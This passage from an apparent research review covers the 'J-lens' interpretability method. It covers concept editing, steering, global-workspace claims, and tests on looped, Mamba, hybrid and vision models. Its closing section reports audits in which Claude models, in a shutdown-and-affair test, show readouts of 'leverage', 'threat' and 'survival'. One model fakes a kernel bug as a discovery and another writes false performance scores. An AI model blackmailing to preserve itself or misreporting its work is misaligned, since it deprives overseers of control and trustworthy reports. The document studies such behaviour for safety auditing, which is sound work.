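*JLence*, an individual's reproduction on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, shows how an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. Swapping France for China on Gemma 2 9B changed the answers for capital, language, continent and currency together. But it also changed the answer to a question about Germany, where "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the edit and "Beijing" had 0.72 after it. The experimenter concluded that the edit had replaced European countries in general with China. The Germany answer survived on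 Qwen2.5 7B, with "Beijing" at only about 0.005, but not on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model therefore needs a check with a related concept, because success on the intended question doesn't show how specific the edit was.

Nanda's group also steered Qwen away from the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence", which had appeared in its readouts on ambiguous text. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unedited model explained the pun, while the steered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. The steering also made the model less likely to continue a poem in rhyme. The group chose the strongest steering that left the text coherent, and selected the prompts by hand. Steering at a single position didn't work, and plain ablation had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary and notes that more general damage from steering is hard to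 rule out.

### Instructions to hold or ignore a concept

An experimenter can also try to change the J-space by asking the model to do it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence from the silent-arithmetic test. At the same point in the sentence, "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers, with "lemon" nearby.

The researchers told models either to think about a target or to ignore it. The targets were categories of objects, sums and line lengths. When the models were given no instruction, the target almost never appeared in the readout. When they were told to think about it, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and generally more often in larger models. When they were told to ignore it, the rate was much lower but still above zero. The researchers compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told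 not to think of something think of it more.

Some of this is probably priming, since mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. But priming doesn't explain why "think about" and "ignore" had different effects, because both instructions mention the concept. Telling the model "don't think about" a concept also suppressed it less than telling it to "ignore" the concept. Nanda, who had moderate success with this experiment on Qwen, was surprised that it worked at all and can't explain the mechanism in detail.

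When the model was told not to think about a concept, other words appeared alongside the forbidden concept. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" entered the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the rates were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model noticing its own failure, but acknowledge that the instruction itself might produce these words, whether or not the model fails.

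### What the edits harm and what they spare

The Spanish-to-French swap described earlier changed Sonnet 4.5's answers to questions but not the language in which it continued the text, and the researchers found the same pattern on eight passages. The model also still detected when a passage switched languages partway through. They conclude that answering explicit questions depends on the J-space and that routine processing doesn't. However, they made the swap only on the question's tokens. The Spanish component was still intact on the passage's tokens, so the model could have used it to continue the text.

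In their second test, on line lengths, they changed every count in the forties to the corresponding count in the sixties, at all positions. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when the task was to give a line's length, and from F to S when the task was to give the first letter of the count. Its line breaks did not move. Editing every position avoids the problem of unedited positions, but the swap had little to exchange in the line-break task because, as noted earlier, the readout contains no numbers there.

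In a broader experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept the directions for the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the errors often looked like the result of missing context. For example, the model's continuation of a clinical paper was fluent but no longer matched the paper's specific topic.

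The next experiment used 14 tasks. The widest ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability, finding the odd one out, or extracting answers from a passage. It reduced performance to well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on two-step questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia.

Anthropic's summary for general readers says Claude had "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" and that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. The drop in trivia scores doesn't fit that description well. The ablation may instead harm tasks in which the model has to produce specific content, since in all the spared tasks it could choose a label, pick from a list or copy from a passage. However, the mathematics results favour the explanation that the ablation impairs reasoning, because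 it did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing out the steps would reduce the need to hold intermediate results internally.

*JLence* found no such selectivity on smaller models. On Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 strong J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning scores by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for 40 random directions. On routine tasks, the J-space ablation reduced scores by 17.4% and the random one by 42.9%. The Spanish-to-French swap also changed the continuation into fluent French. *JLence* attributes the difference from Anthropic's results to model size and method. The Gemma test removed a fixed set of directions, whereas Anthropic selected the active ones at each position. But *JLence* also tested active directions on the two Qwen models, and removing the same number of random directions did at least as much damage.

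Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test that separates saying a word from deliberately avoiding it. Anthropic's team gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier ones left naming almost intact, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. This increase is the opposite of what one would expect from the lens, and it is good evidence that the early representation does something other than prepare the word for output. Dehaene and Naccache also report early results from a test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. They write that J-space ablation harmed prediction of the last word when other words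 came in between, but not when the two were adjacent.

### The global workspace interpretation

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. It describes the brain as many specialised processors working in parallel, mostly unconsciously. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all the processors. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on networks of neurons.

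Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. They cite five properties: the model can report the J-space's contents, change them on instruction, reason with them, and use them in many kinds of task, while routine processing continues without them. They also looked for a mechanism that spreads these contents, and identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully between positions. Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model named injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

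The researchers' claim concerns access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, speech and control of action. They take no position on phenomenal consciousness, which is whether the model has subjective experience. They also don't claim that a transformer has the brain's architecture. They found no clearly separate processors, and information in a transformer moves forward through the layers instead of circulating in loops. They aren't sure that concepts compete to enter the J-space as sharply as the theory describes for the brain.

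Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they think the paper provides strong evidence for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. They see signs of this, including the attention heads, but aren't fully convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace in the traditional sense, which would require it to connect specialised modules. They note that the paper doesn't show such modules, but they don't object to the name "global workspace".

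Dehaene and Naccache are more favourable. Under their theory, a conscious machine must make information globally available and monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement, and they see early signs of the second in words such as "damn". They hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so the result bears directly on consciousness. But they list important differences between the model and people, including the model's lack of self-sustaining activity. They had also asked for better evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The researchers partly met that request with the blended-countries experiment, which they added after their first draft. Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the J-space's capacity limits resemble those of the human workspace.

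The Intrinsic Perspective rejects the interpretation. It argues that Anthropic dropped most of the theory's usual requirements and kept those that go naturally with reportability, which makes the resulting theory nearly impossible to refute. The sharp division of Sonnet 4.5's layers into early, middle and late groups could have been independent evidence, but an outside analysis of open models didn't find it, though the essay treats that analysis as provisional. The essay also points out that Gurnee and colleagues call their boundary between the workspace and the final layers "somewhat post-hoc". These objections are a serious problem for the claim about consciousness, but much less of one for the finding that changing "spider" to "ant" changes the number of legs in the model's answer, because that finding doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. Nanda makes a similar distinction. He is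 persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues tested a prediction of their account. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something when asked should also change its behaviour when nobody asks. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to request one. They then tested whether the model would admit to a fabricated software bug, without asking it to reflect, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, the same kind of ablation reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda thinks many theories of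 how language models work could have motivated this training method, so he doesn't count its success as much evidence for this account.

In one ablation experiment, removing part of the J-space made Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models describe their own "stream of consciousness" in much more mechanical language. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The ablation had the same effect on their descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone long out of touch. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so the result can't show whether a model's descriptions of itself are accurate. Butlin and his co-authors say the paper as a whole should modestly raise the probability that language models are phenomenally conscious. They remain highly uncertain, partly because consciousness may require a living body or some other condition that humans meet and these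 models don't.

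## Tests on looped, recurrent, hybrid and vision models

Averaging derivatives doesn't depend on the transformer's design. A gradient lens needs a differentiable path from an internal state to the output, a way to record that state, and labeled outputs, such as the words in a vocabulary.

The J-lens makes one assumption based on the transformer, that the residual stream holds the content worth reading. A transformer's attention layers use vectors computed from the residual stream at earlier tokens, so a lens on that stream can examine the same information. Other designs keep a separate memory or run the same layers several times, so researchers have to work out where to read and how far ahead to differentiate.

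In 2024, before the J-lens, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested whether tuned lenses and steering work on recurrent language models. According to *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, they found that some transformer methods transfer to these models.

### Unrolling a looped transformer

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a word, which lets a small model do more computation. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (September 2026), Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid studied two of them:

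- Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. Its training also scored the prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop has to end in a state that the output layer can read.
- Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests, and two closing layers. Its training scored only the final output. Each run of the core, called a recurrence, receives the opening layers' encoding of the prompt again.

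To fit a lens, they unrolled each model by treating every use of a layer as a separate "virtual" layer. This gives Ouro 192 virtual layers and Huginn 68. Ouro's layer 10, for example, becomes virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154. The chain rule applies to the unrolled network as usual, so the derivatives are exact.

In a looped model, an ordinary recording program overwrites each layer's activation on every loop and keeps only the last one. Huginn's code can also run some recurrences with gradient tracking switched off, which makes every Jacobian through them zero without any error message.

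Wang and Reid first fitted the lens with the final layer as its target, as on an ordinary transformer. On Ouro, it returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, targeting the end of that loop, and concepts appeared in the readouts. For a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop's readout contained "boots" and "footwear", and the second loop's contained "Italy".

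### Where Ouro's lens loses Italy

To find out why the first lens had failed, Wang and Reid chose pairs of activations that both represented Italy. They multiplied the earlier activation by the averaged Jacobian between the two layers, then checked whether "Italy" was still readable in the result. They also measured the cosine between this result and the true later activation, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, they also ran the test on Qwen3.6 27B, which has 64 separate layers.

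| Path | Distance in layers | Cosine with the true activation | Italy still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, middle layers to a later layer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The proposed explanation is that each loop converts its results into a form that the output layer can decode, and the next loop converts them back through nonlinear steps that a single averaged matrix can't capture. In support of this, the logit lens agreed with the model's final prediction for up to 92% of tokens at the loop ends, but only 71% one layer before the end of the last loop. Huginn has no such training at the end of each recurrence, and concepts stay readable from one recurrence to the next.

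The tracking test follows one concept on one riddle. The linear map fails, but Ouro still represents Italy in loop 3. The model may have passed the concept on in a form that the lens can't track, or recomputed it from the prompt.

Editing experiments suggest that the later loops partly recompute the answer and partly rely on the output of earlier loops. When the researchers swapped a concept only in loop 2, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop in the trials that failed. By loop 4 it had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back in first place. Removing a concept's J-lens direction in loop 2 alone changed none of 42 correct answers. Both results look like recomputation. But removing ten J-lens directions per activation in the same loop left only 6 of the 42 answers correct, so the later loops must also depend on loop 2's output.

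An edit to Ouro therefore works best if the researcher repeats it in every remaining loop. Editing loops 2 to 4 succeeded in 38% of 192 trials, which replaced, say, one country with another and checked the answer to a question about it. Editing a single loop succeeded in 21–29%, and the rate for Qwen was 42%. Doubling the strength of the edit reduced Ouro's success rate to 7%, whereas doubling had helped on Sonnet 4.5.

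### Huginn's two-recurrence range

Huginn's lenses work only close to the recurrence they target. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens for recurrence 4 ranked "Tokyo" first only at recurrences 2 and 3. The lens for recurrence 8 ranked it first only at 7, the lens for 12 at 10 and 11, and the lens for 16 at 14 and 15. The answer was present by recurrence 2, so a researcher who used only the final lens might wrongly conclude that Huginn works it out at the end.

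Uneven spacing of the lenses can be similarly misleading. With four lenses, the number of readable concepts seemed to grow with depth. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens to the end of every recurrence, the count stayed roughly level through most of the core. The core uses the same weights in every recurrence, and lenses fitted separately for recurrences 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so one recurrence's lens can be used for the others instead of fitting a new one each time.

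Although the answer is present throughout, Huginn seems to keep recomputing it from the prompt rather than storing it, with a memory of about two recurrences. When the researchers stopped feeding in the prompt's encoding from recurrence 8, the hidden answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence, then to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they instead replaced the encoding with that of a slightly different prompt, the model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the replacement began at recurrence 12.

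Edits have the same short range. In the 192-trial test, editing near the end of the last recurrences worked in 13% of trials, and adding edits further back made no difference. Editing only the next-to-last stretch worked in 3%. Huginn answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly, so the edits' low success rate is partly due to gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Rerouting a concept and injecting one

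Huginn did best of the three models on a swap test but failed an injection test completely. In the swap test, the researchers replaced a concept the model was about to name, such as a sport, with a different one. The new word entered Huginn's top five predictions in 124 of 126 trials (98%). Ouro succeeded in 80% of the swaps and Qwen in 69%. In the injection test, the researchers added a concept the model wasn't already computing and asked what it was thinking of. The injected concept was Ouro's top answer in 31% of trials. Qwen never named an injected concept, and none of the 97 concepts injected into Huginn reached its top 100 predictions.

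The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts the same word that defines the edited vector. To explain the injection result, Wang and Reid observe that only Ouro's training scored every loop and suggest that a model needs this to put new content into words. That can't be a general requirement, because Sonnet 4.5 named injected concepts in most trials and Anthropic's paper describes no such training. These three models also differ in size and architecture, not only in training.

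All three models failed a test in which they had to think of an unnamed concept given only its category. They may not have followed the instruction. Wang and Reid argue instead that the lens can't show content that isn't influencing the next word. But the lens's matrix doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can show such content. It did so for Sonnet 4.5 in the silent-arithmetic test, and in Wang and Reid's version of that test, 17 of 21 concepts stayed readable in Ouro.

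### Why a good fit doesn't validate a lens

In the Italy test, the path that lost the concept had a higher cosine than the Qwen path that kept it. On that Qwen path, the lens's top word also matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time. Scores like these describe the whole vector, and a concept can be a tiny part of it. If Italy accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, a map could delete only Italy and still have a cosine of 0.995.

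Another possible check is to compare a long-range lens with the product of two shorter ones. The chain rule guarantees that they agree for a single text, but not when each lens is averaged over many texts. Suppose the first stage of the path multiplies a signal by 1 in half of the texts and by −1 in the rest, and the second stage always multiplies it by the same number as the first. The whole path then multiplies the signal by 1 in every text, but each stage averages to 0, so the product of the two averages is 0.

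Huginn did worst on this check, with cosines of 0.25–0.84 between the direct lens and the product. Qwen's cosines were 0.69–0.95, and Ouro's were 0.94–1.00, even though Ouro's paths cross the same loop ends where its lens stops reading out Italy. Wang and Reid therefore accept a readout only if it ranks a known concept far better than chance and edits along its directions change the output as expected.

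### A lens for Mamba's memory

Mamba is a family of language models that replaces attention with a recurrent state, a block of numbers of fixed size that each layer updates at every token. Leaving out the layer number, the update is

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state to keep, $B_t$ what to write to the state, $C_t$ what to read from it, and $D_t$ how much of the input to pass directly to the output. The model computes these last four quantities from its input, so it can keep some information in the state and let other information decay.

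In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, also from September 2026, Wang and Reid fitted lenses to this state. Let $Z$ be the sum of the final-layer vectors at the current and later tokens. A nudge to $s_t$ can affect $Z$ through the layer's current output or through its next state:

$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_t}\,C_t + \frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,A_{t+1}$$

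The code works backwards from the last token. Averaging the whole expression over many texts gives the state lens. Averaging only the first term gives a control, the readout-only lens, which leaves out whatever the layer stores for later.

For example, suppose the state is a single number with $C = 2$, and each unit of output adds one unit to $Z$. The readout-only derivative is 2 for any $A$. With $A = 0.9$, the full derivative is $2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + \dots$, which approaches 20 in a long text. With $A = 0.5$, it approaches only 4. The state lens therefore gives more weight to numbers that fade slowly.

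The state lens and the ordinary J-lens both translate into final-layer coordinates, so researchers can add the two results. The "joint" readout in the table below is the sum after scaling both to equal length.

### What the state reveals

Wang and Reid tested the state lens and the residual J-lens on the six sets of prompts with known hidden concepts. The state lens beat the residual J-lens on five sets for Mamba-1, all six for Mamba-2, five for one version of Mamba-3 and four for another. These counts slightly favour the state lens because they use whichever of its variants did better on each set. The sum of the two readouts beat the residual J-lens on all six sets for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and on five for each version of Mamba-3.

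The table gives the scores for Mamba-2 (2.7 billion parameters), measured as the area under the pass@k curve up to $k = 100$. For the scrambled control, the researchers shuffled the state's numbers before applying the lens.

| Task family | Logit lens | Residual J-lens | State lens | Joint | Scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
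| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The scrambled control shows that the state lens depends on the state's contents, not just on having more numbers as input. The control scores higher on arithmetic than on the other sets, probably because small numbers are easy to get right by chance. On poetry, the logit lens scored no better than the scrambled state, so the low poetry scores deserve little weight.

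The residual J-lens is also a weak baseline on this model. The plain logit lens beat it on three of the six sets, including arithmetic, where the logit lens scored 0.647 and the J-lens 0.460. The state scored 0.795 on arithmetic, still clearly ahead of both. It also stayed ahead of the residual J-lens on all six sets when the comparison used only the middle half of the layers.

Another experiment also found a large effect with little readable content. The researchers looked for 16 output directions that the residual and state lenses share. On Mamba-2, these directions held 55% of the residual lens's squared size and 66% of the state lens's. On multihop prompts, the full joint readout scored 0.679. It scored 0.643 with the shared directions removed and only 0.233 with those directions alone.

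### Content that stays in the state

One prompt asked what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle, and Mamba-2 correctly answered Canada. Its state lens at block 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer over the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

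The concept "May" was an exception. When Mamba-2 was asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual readout near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top 100. The model still gave the right answer, 5.

For a broader test, Wang and Reid had the models read lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words were in the state lens's top five at one or more layers. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for one version of Mamba-3. With the residual J-lens, the average was 2.1 for Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of similar size. These counts depend heavily on how many layers the researchers read. Mamba-1's average was 0.3 when they read a sample of layers instead of all 63.

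Some of the hits may also come from association, as with Sonnet 4.5's readouts on lists of related words. The list printed in the paper has groups of 20 words, such as countries and cities. Counting how many words from the same categories appear in the readouts even though the model hasn't read them would show how many hits reflect memory rather than association.

### Edits that change the word but not the answer

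A model's answer may not depend on the content that can be read from its state. Mamba-2 had the best state readouts, but when Wang and Reid removed up to ten J-lens directions from its state at each token and middle layer, all 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. This test found no evidence that Mamba-2 relies on those directions.

They also tried to replace one concept with another. A coordinate swap lowers the target when the activation already contains more of the target than the source. A simpler edit, the projection transfer, moves the amount of the source concept to the target, but this also lowers the target if that amount is negative. For example, if the two directions are at right angles and the activation contains −2 units of the source and 1 of the target, the transfer leaves the target at −1.

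Their solution, sign-guarded steering, ignores the sign:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + |h \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the source and target directions, scaled to length 1. In the example, the target now rises from 1 to 3.

The next table shows how often each edit put the target word in the model's top five when the model had to name something, such as a country. The researchers edited the residual stream and the recurrent state together. Pythia has no recurrent state, so they edited only its residual stream. Nemotron 3.5 is a hybrid model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention.

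| Model | Coordinate swap | Projection transfer | Sign-guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 14% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 97% | 93% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 94% | 100% |
| Pythia | 61% | 100% | 75% |

The sign-guarded edit beat the swap on every model, but beat the simpler transfer only on Mamba-2 and Nemotron. The edits differ in size, so a higher success rate doesn't mean a method is more efficient. Random changes of the same size as the sign-guarded edit rarely worked, which shows the direction matters.

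The results were much worse when the model had to use the new concept. In one of 90 two-step questions, the edit replaced Einstein with Newton and the model had to give the person's first name. The right answer was "Isaac", but all four recurrent models answered "Newton" with sign-guarded steering.

| Requested answers out of 90 | Coordinate swap | Projection transfer | Sign-guarded | Sign-guarded output was the edited concept |
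|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 15 | 31 | 1 | 73 |
| Pythia | 5 | 9 | 2 | 72 |

The sign-guarded edit seems to push the word itself into the output so strongly that it displaces the answer, which is the problem the circularity objection describes. Editing in fewer places sometimes helped. On Mamba-3, a sign-guarded edit to the state alone produced the requested answer 16 times, compared with none when the researchers also edited the residual stream.

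### Hybrid models and the unread cache

Many current models combine attention with recurrent layers. *PrefixChain* (2026) lists Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 among the models that use recurrent states. The attention layers cache vectors for every past token, while the recurrent layers overwrite a state of fixed size. A researcher who wants to read that state at an earlier token has to save it when the model processes that token.

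*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) compares the recurrent state and the KV cache in Qwen3.5 4B, which has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. The recurrent state holds about 12.6 million numbers at any context length. The cache grows by 16,384 numbers per token, so it overtakes the state at 768 tokens and is 13 times as large by 10,000 tokens.

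Nemotron 3.5 has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. Wang and Reid read its residual stream and recurrent states but not its attention cache. The residual J-lens beat the logit lens on only one of the six sets of prompts, and adding the recurrent states improved on the residual J-lens for four. A concept missing from both readouts could still be in the cache. Applying a residual lens at earlier tokens would give an indirect view of the cache, because the cached vectors come from the residual stream at those tokens.

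Although both places are readable in Nemotron, the model named a concept injected into its recurrent state in 93 of 99 trials and never named one injected into its residual stream. Mamba-3 named the concept in 49 of 101 trials when it was injected into the state, and in 6 when it was injected into the residual stream. Neither model has loops for training to score, so these results are further evidence that Ouro's kind of training isn't a general requirement. As in Anthropic's version of the test, the reply already included a claim that the model had detected something, so these rates don't measure detection.

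The baseline for the looped-transformer results may itself be a hybrid, which could affect how to interpret them. Wang and Reid treat Qwen3.6 27B as their standard transformer, but Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 both have recurrent layers. If Qwen3.6 does too, it has a recurrent memory that the lens didn't read. Even so, the J-lens often worked on the Qwen3.5 hybrids in earlier sections by reading only the residual stream.

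### Reading images in words

A model that takes images cuts them into patches and computes a vector for each patch. In a vision-language model, the patches affect which words the model produces, so a lens can compute the gradient of the model's word outputs with respect to a patch's vector.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found that the standard method needed changes for images. Image tokens often greatly outnumber text tokens, so they averaged over each kind separately and counted only effects on text positions. Their first readouts for almost every picture also included words like "photo" and "image". Subtracting the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs removed most of these words and moved the name of the pictured object up the ranking.

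With these changes, the researchers could read Qwen3-VL 8B one image patch at a time. In a kitchen scene, "banana" and "apple" appeared over the fruit. In a desk scene, the best match for a plant pot was "cup" at layer 18 of the vision encoder and "plant" at layer 25. The maps show only the best match from a short list of words the researchers chose for each scene, so they look tidier than a ranking of the full vocabulary would.

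Huang and Wang also edited the model's activations while it processed an image of a Canadian flag. Swapping the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed its answer about which country the flag represents, but its answer about the capital remained Ottawa. They then chose 25 directions per country, including ones for words like "maple", and replaced the activations' components along those directions with those from a run on the Australian flag. This changed the answer about the capital to Canberra. Five directions per country were enough for nearly every pair of flags.

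This second edit is a less specific test than the swap, because the replacement values come from a run in which the model was already computing "Canberra". The researchers left out the directions for the capitals' names, but other directions overlap with them. Still, the result suggests that a single word's vector captures too little of the information about a country that the model derives from its flag.

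In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training only an adapter of 50 million parameters. On a photo of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" on the image patches showing the dog until the middle layers, while the J-lens ranked "dog" higher from layer 12 of 78. They conclude that the adapter already supplies the concept and that the language model only translates it into words.

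The lens alone can't establish that the concept "dog" is already present at layer 12, because a J-lens readout there includes the average effect of all the later layers. It would also show "dog" if those layers built the concept from simpler visual features. A probe on the adapter's output gives better evidence. It separated object from background with an AUC of 0.96, although that is an easier task than recognising a dog.

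### One model's vectors in another

Murphy and Brostow compared J-lens vectors across models in November 2026. Each model has its own coordinates, so they looked for a rotation that lines up the vectors for the same words in two models. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if one lines up the vectors, they form the same pattern in both models. They fitted the rotation on some words and tested it on others.

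Across 23 language models, the similarity between these patterns averaged 0.78 in late layers for models from different families, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Much of this similarity comes from the output vocabulary. The unembedding matrices alone scored 0.64, and models with trained unembeddings but random layers scored 0.57, so the trained layers add to the similarity but don't account for most of it.

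The rotated vectors also worked as edits. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B and rotated it into the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL 2B. Adding it to the patches of a dog photo made the model report an elephant. With two dog photos side by side, edits of this kind changed the answer for only the edited half in 92% of tests. Murphy and Brostow also edited full images and asked about the object's attributes without naming it, which is a less circular test than counting the object's own name. The answers fit the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without the edit.

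Image classifiers that had never seen text gave weaker results. They have a fixed list of classes instead of a vocabulary. A vector rotated from a language model raised the odds of the right class about 20-fold relative to the other classes. On a logarithmic scale, this increase was only 23% of the one produced by the classifier's own vector, and related classes shared two-thirds of it.

The method failed on DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from images without labels. Their classifiers had to be added afterwards, and their J-lens vectors agreed with language models less than vectors from networks with random layers did. Derivatives can be computed for such models, but they don't seem to yield useful words without outputs that the model learned to name.

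### How much the architecture explains

Pythia, which has 2.8 billion parameters, is the most useful comparison for the Mamba results because it is a transformer of about the same size. Its residual J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets of prompts. On arithmetic, Pythia's residual J-lens scored 0.736, far above the 0.460 of Mamba-2's residual J-lens and close to the 0.795 of Mamba-2's state lens. This fits the idea that Mamba-2 keeps in its state some of what a transformer keeps in its residual stream, although the two models also differ in training and vocabulary.

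The same comparison weakens the case that recurrence makes concepts hard to edit. The coordinate swap produced the requested answer 5 times out of 90 on Pythia and 6 or 7 times on the Mamba models. Without any edit, Pythia answered only 19 of the questions correctly and the Mamba models 20 to 27, so this test may not suit small models.

In looped models, the limits on how far a lens can reach seem to follow the loops. Ouro's limits were nearly the same after further training on about 8.3 million reasoning examples. But Ouro and Huginn differ in size, in training objective and in whether they receive the prompt again on each loop. Wang and Reid propose training small models that differ in only one of these respects.

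The mathematics of the lens applies to every model here with a differentiable path, and the lens partly recovers hidden concepts in most of them. Researchers have to establish again for each model where to read, how far a lens can reach and what an edit does, because these findings don't transfer between models.

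## Tests on models with hidden behaviour or knowledge

In the recovery tests, researchers knew which word the lens should show, but someone auditing a model for hidden behaviour usually doesn't. They can read the ranked lists and look for anything odd, or guess some telltale words in advance and count how often those appear. Most controlled studies use the second method, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the words.

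### Audits of Anthropic's own models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits in which researchers read the lists by hand. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Early in the prompt, the readout included "fake" and "fictional". As the model read about the affair, the readout included "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement it included "threat", "survival" and "preservation", and just before the model's turn to reply it included "threatening" and "murder".

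Most of these words fit the emails whatever the model intended. Anyone reading the emails might think of leverage without planning to use it. "Fake" and "fictional" are more informative, because emails about an affair and a shutdown don't normally suggest those words.

Other cases come from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was asked to find a bug in an operating-system kernel. When it failed, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the plan changed, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. Gurnee and colleagues read "panic" as a reaction to failure, but it is also the standard term for a kernel crash. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed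 the false values. The lens helped to show when the model made its decision, but the researchers didn't need it to discover the misbehaviour, which was already visible in both transcripts.

A better-controlled example involves a user who has taken Tylenol and writes that the pain is gone. When the dose was 1,000 mg, a normal amount, the readout at "is" contained "safely" and "safe". When it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The two prompts differ only in the dose, so the change in the readout must come from the model's processing of that number. A reader can also interpret "dangerous" without already knowing a hidden answer.

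### Removing the words for a test

Gurnee and colleagues then asked whether recognising the blackmail scenario as a test affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. They collected words such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation" that had appeared in the readouts, and removed the J-lens directions for these words at every token position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the edit.

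| | Unedited | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
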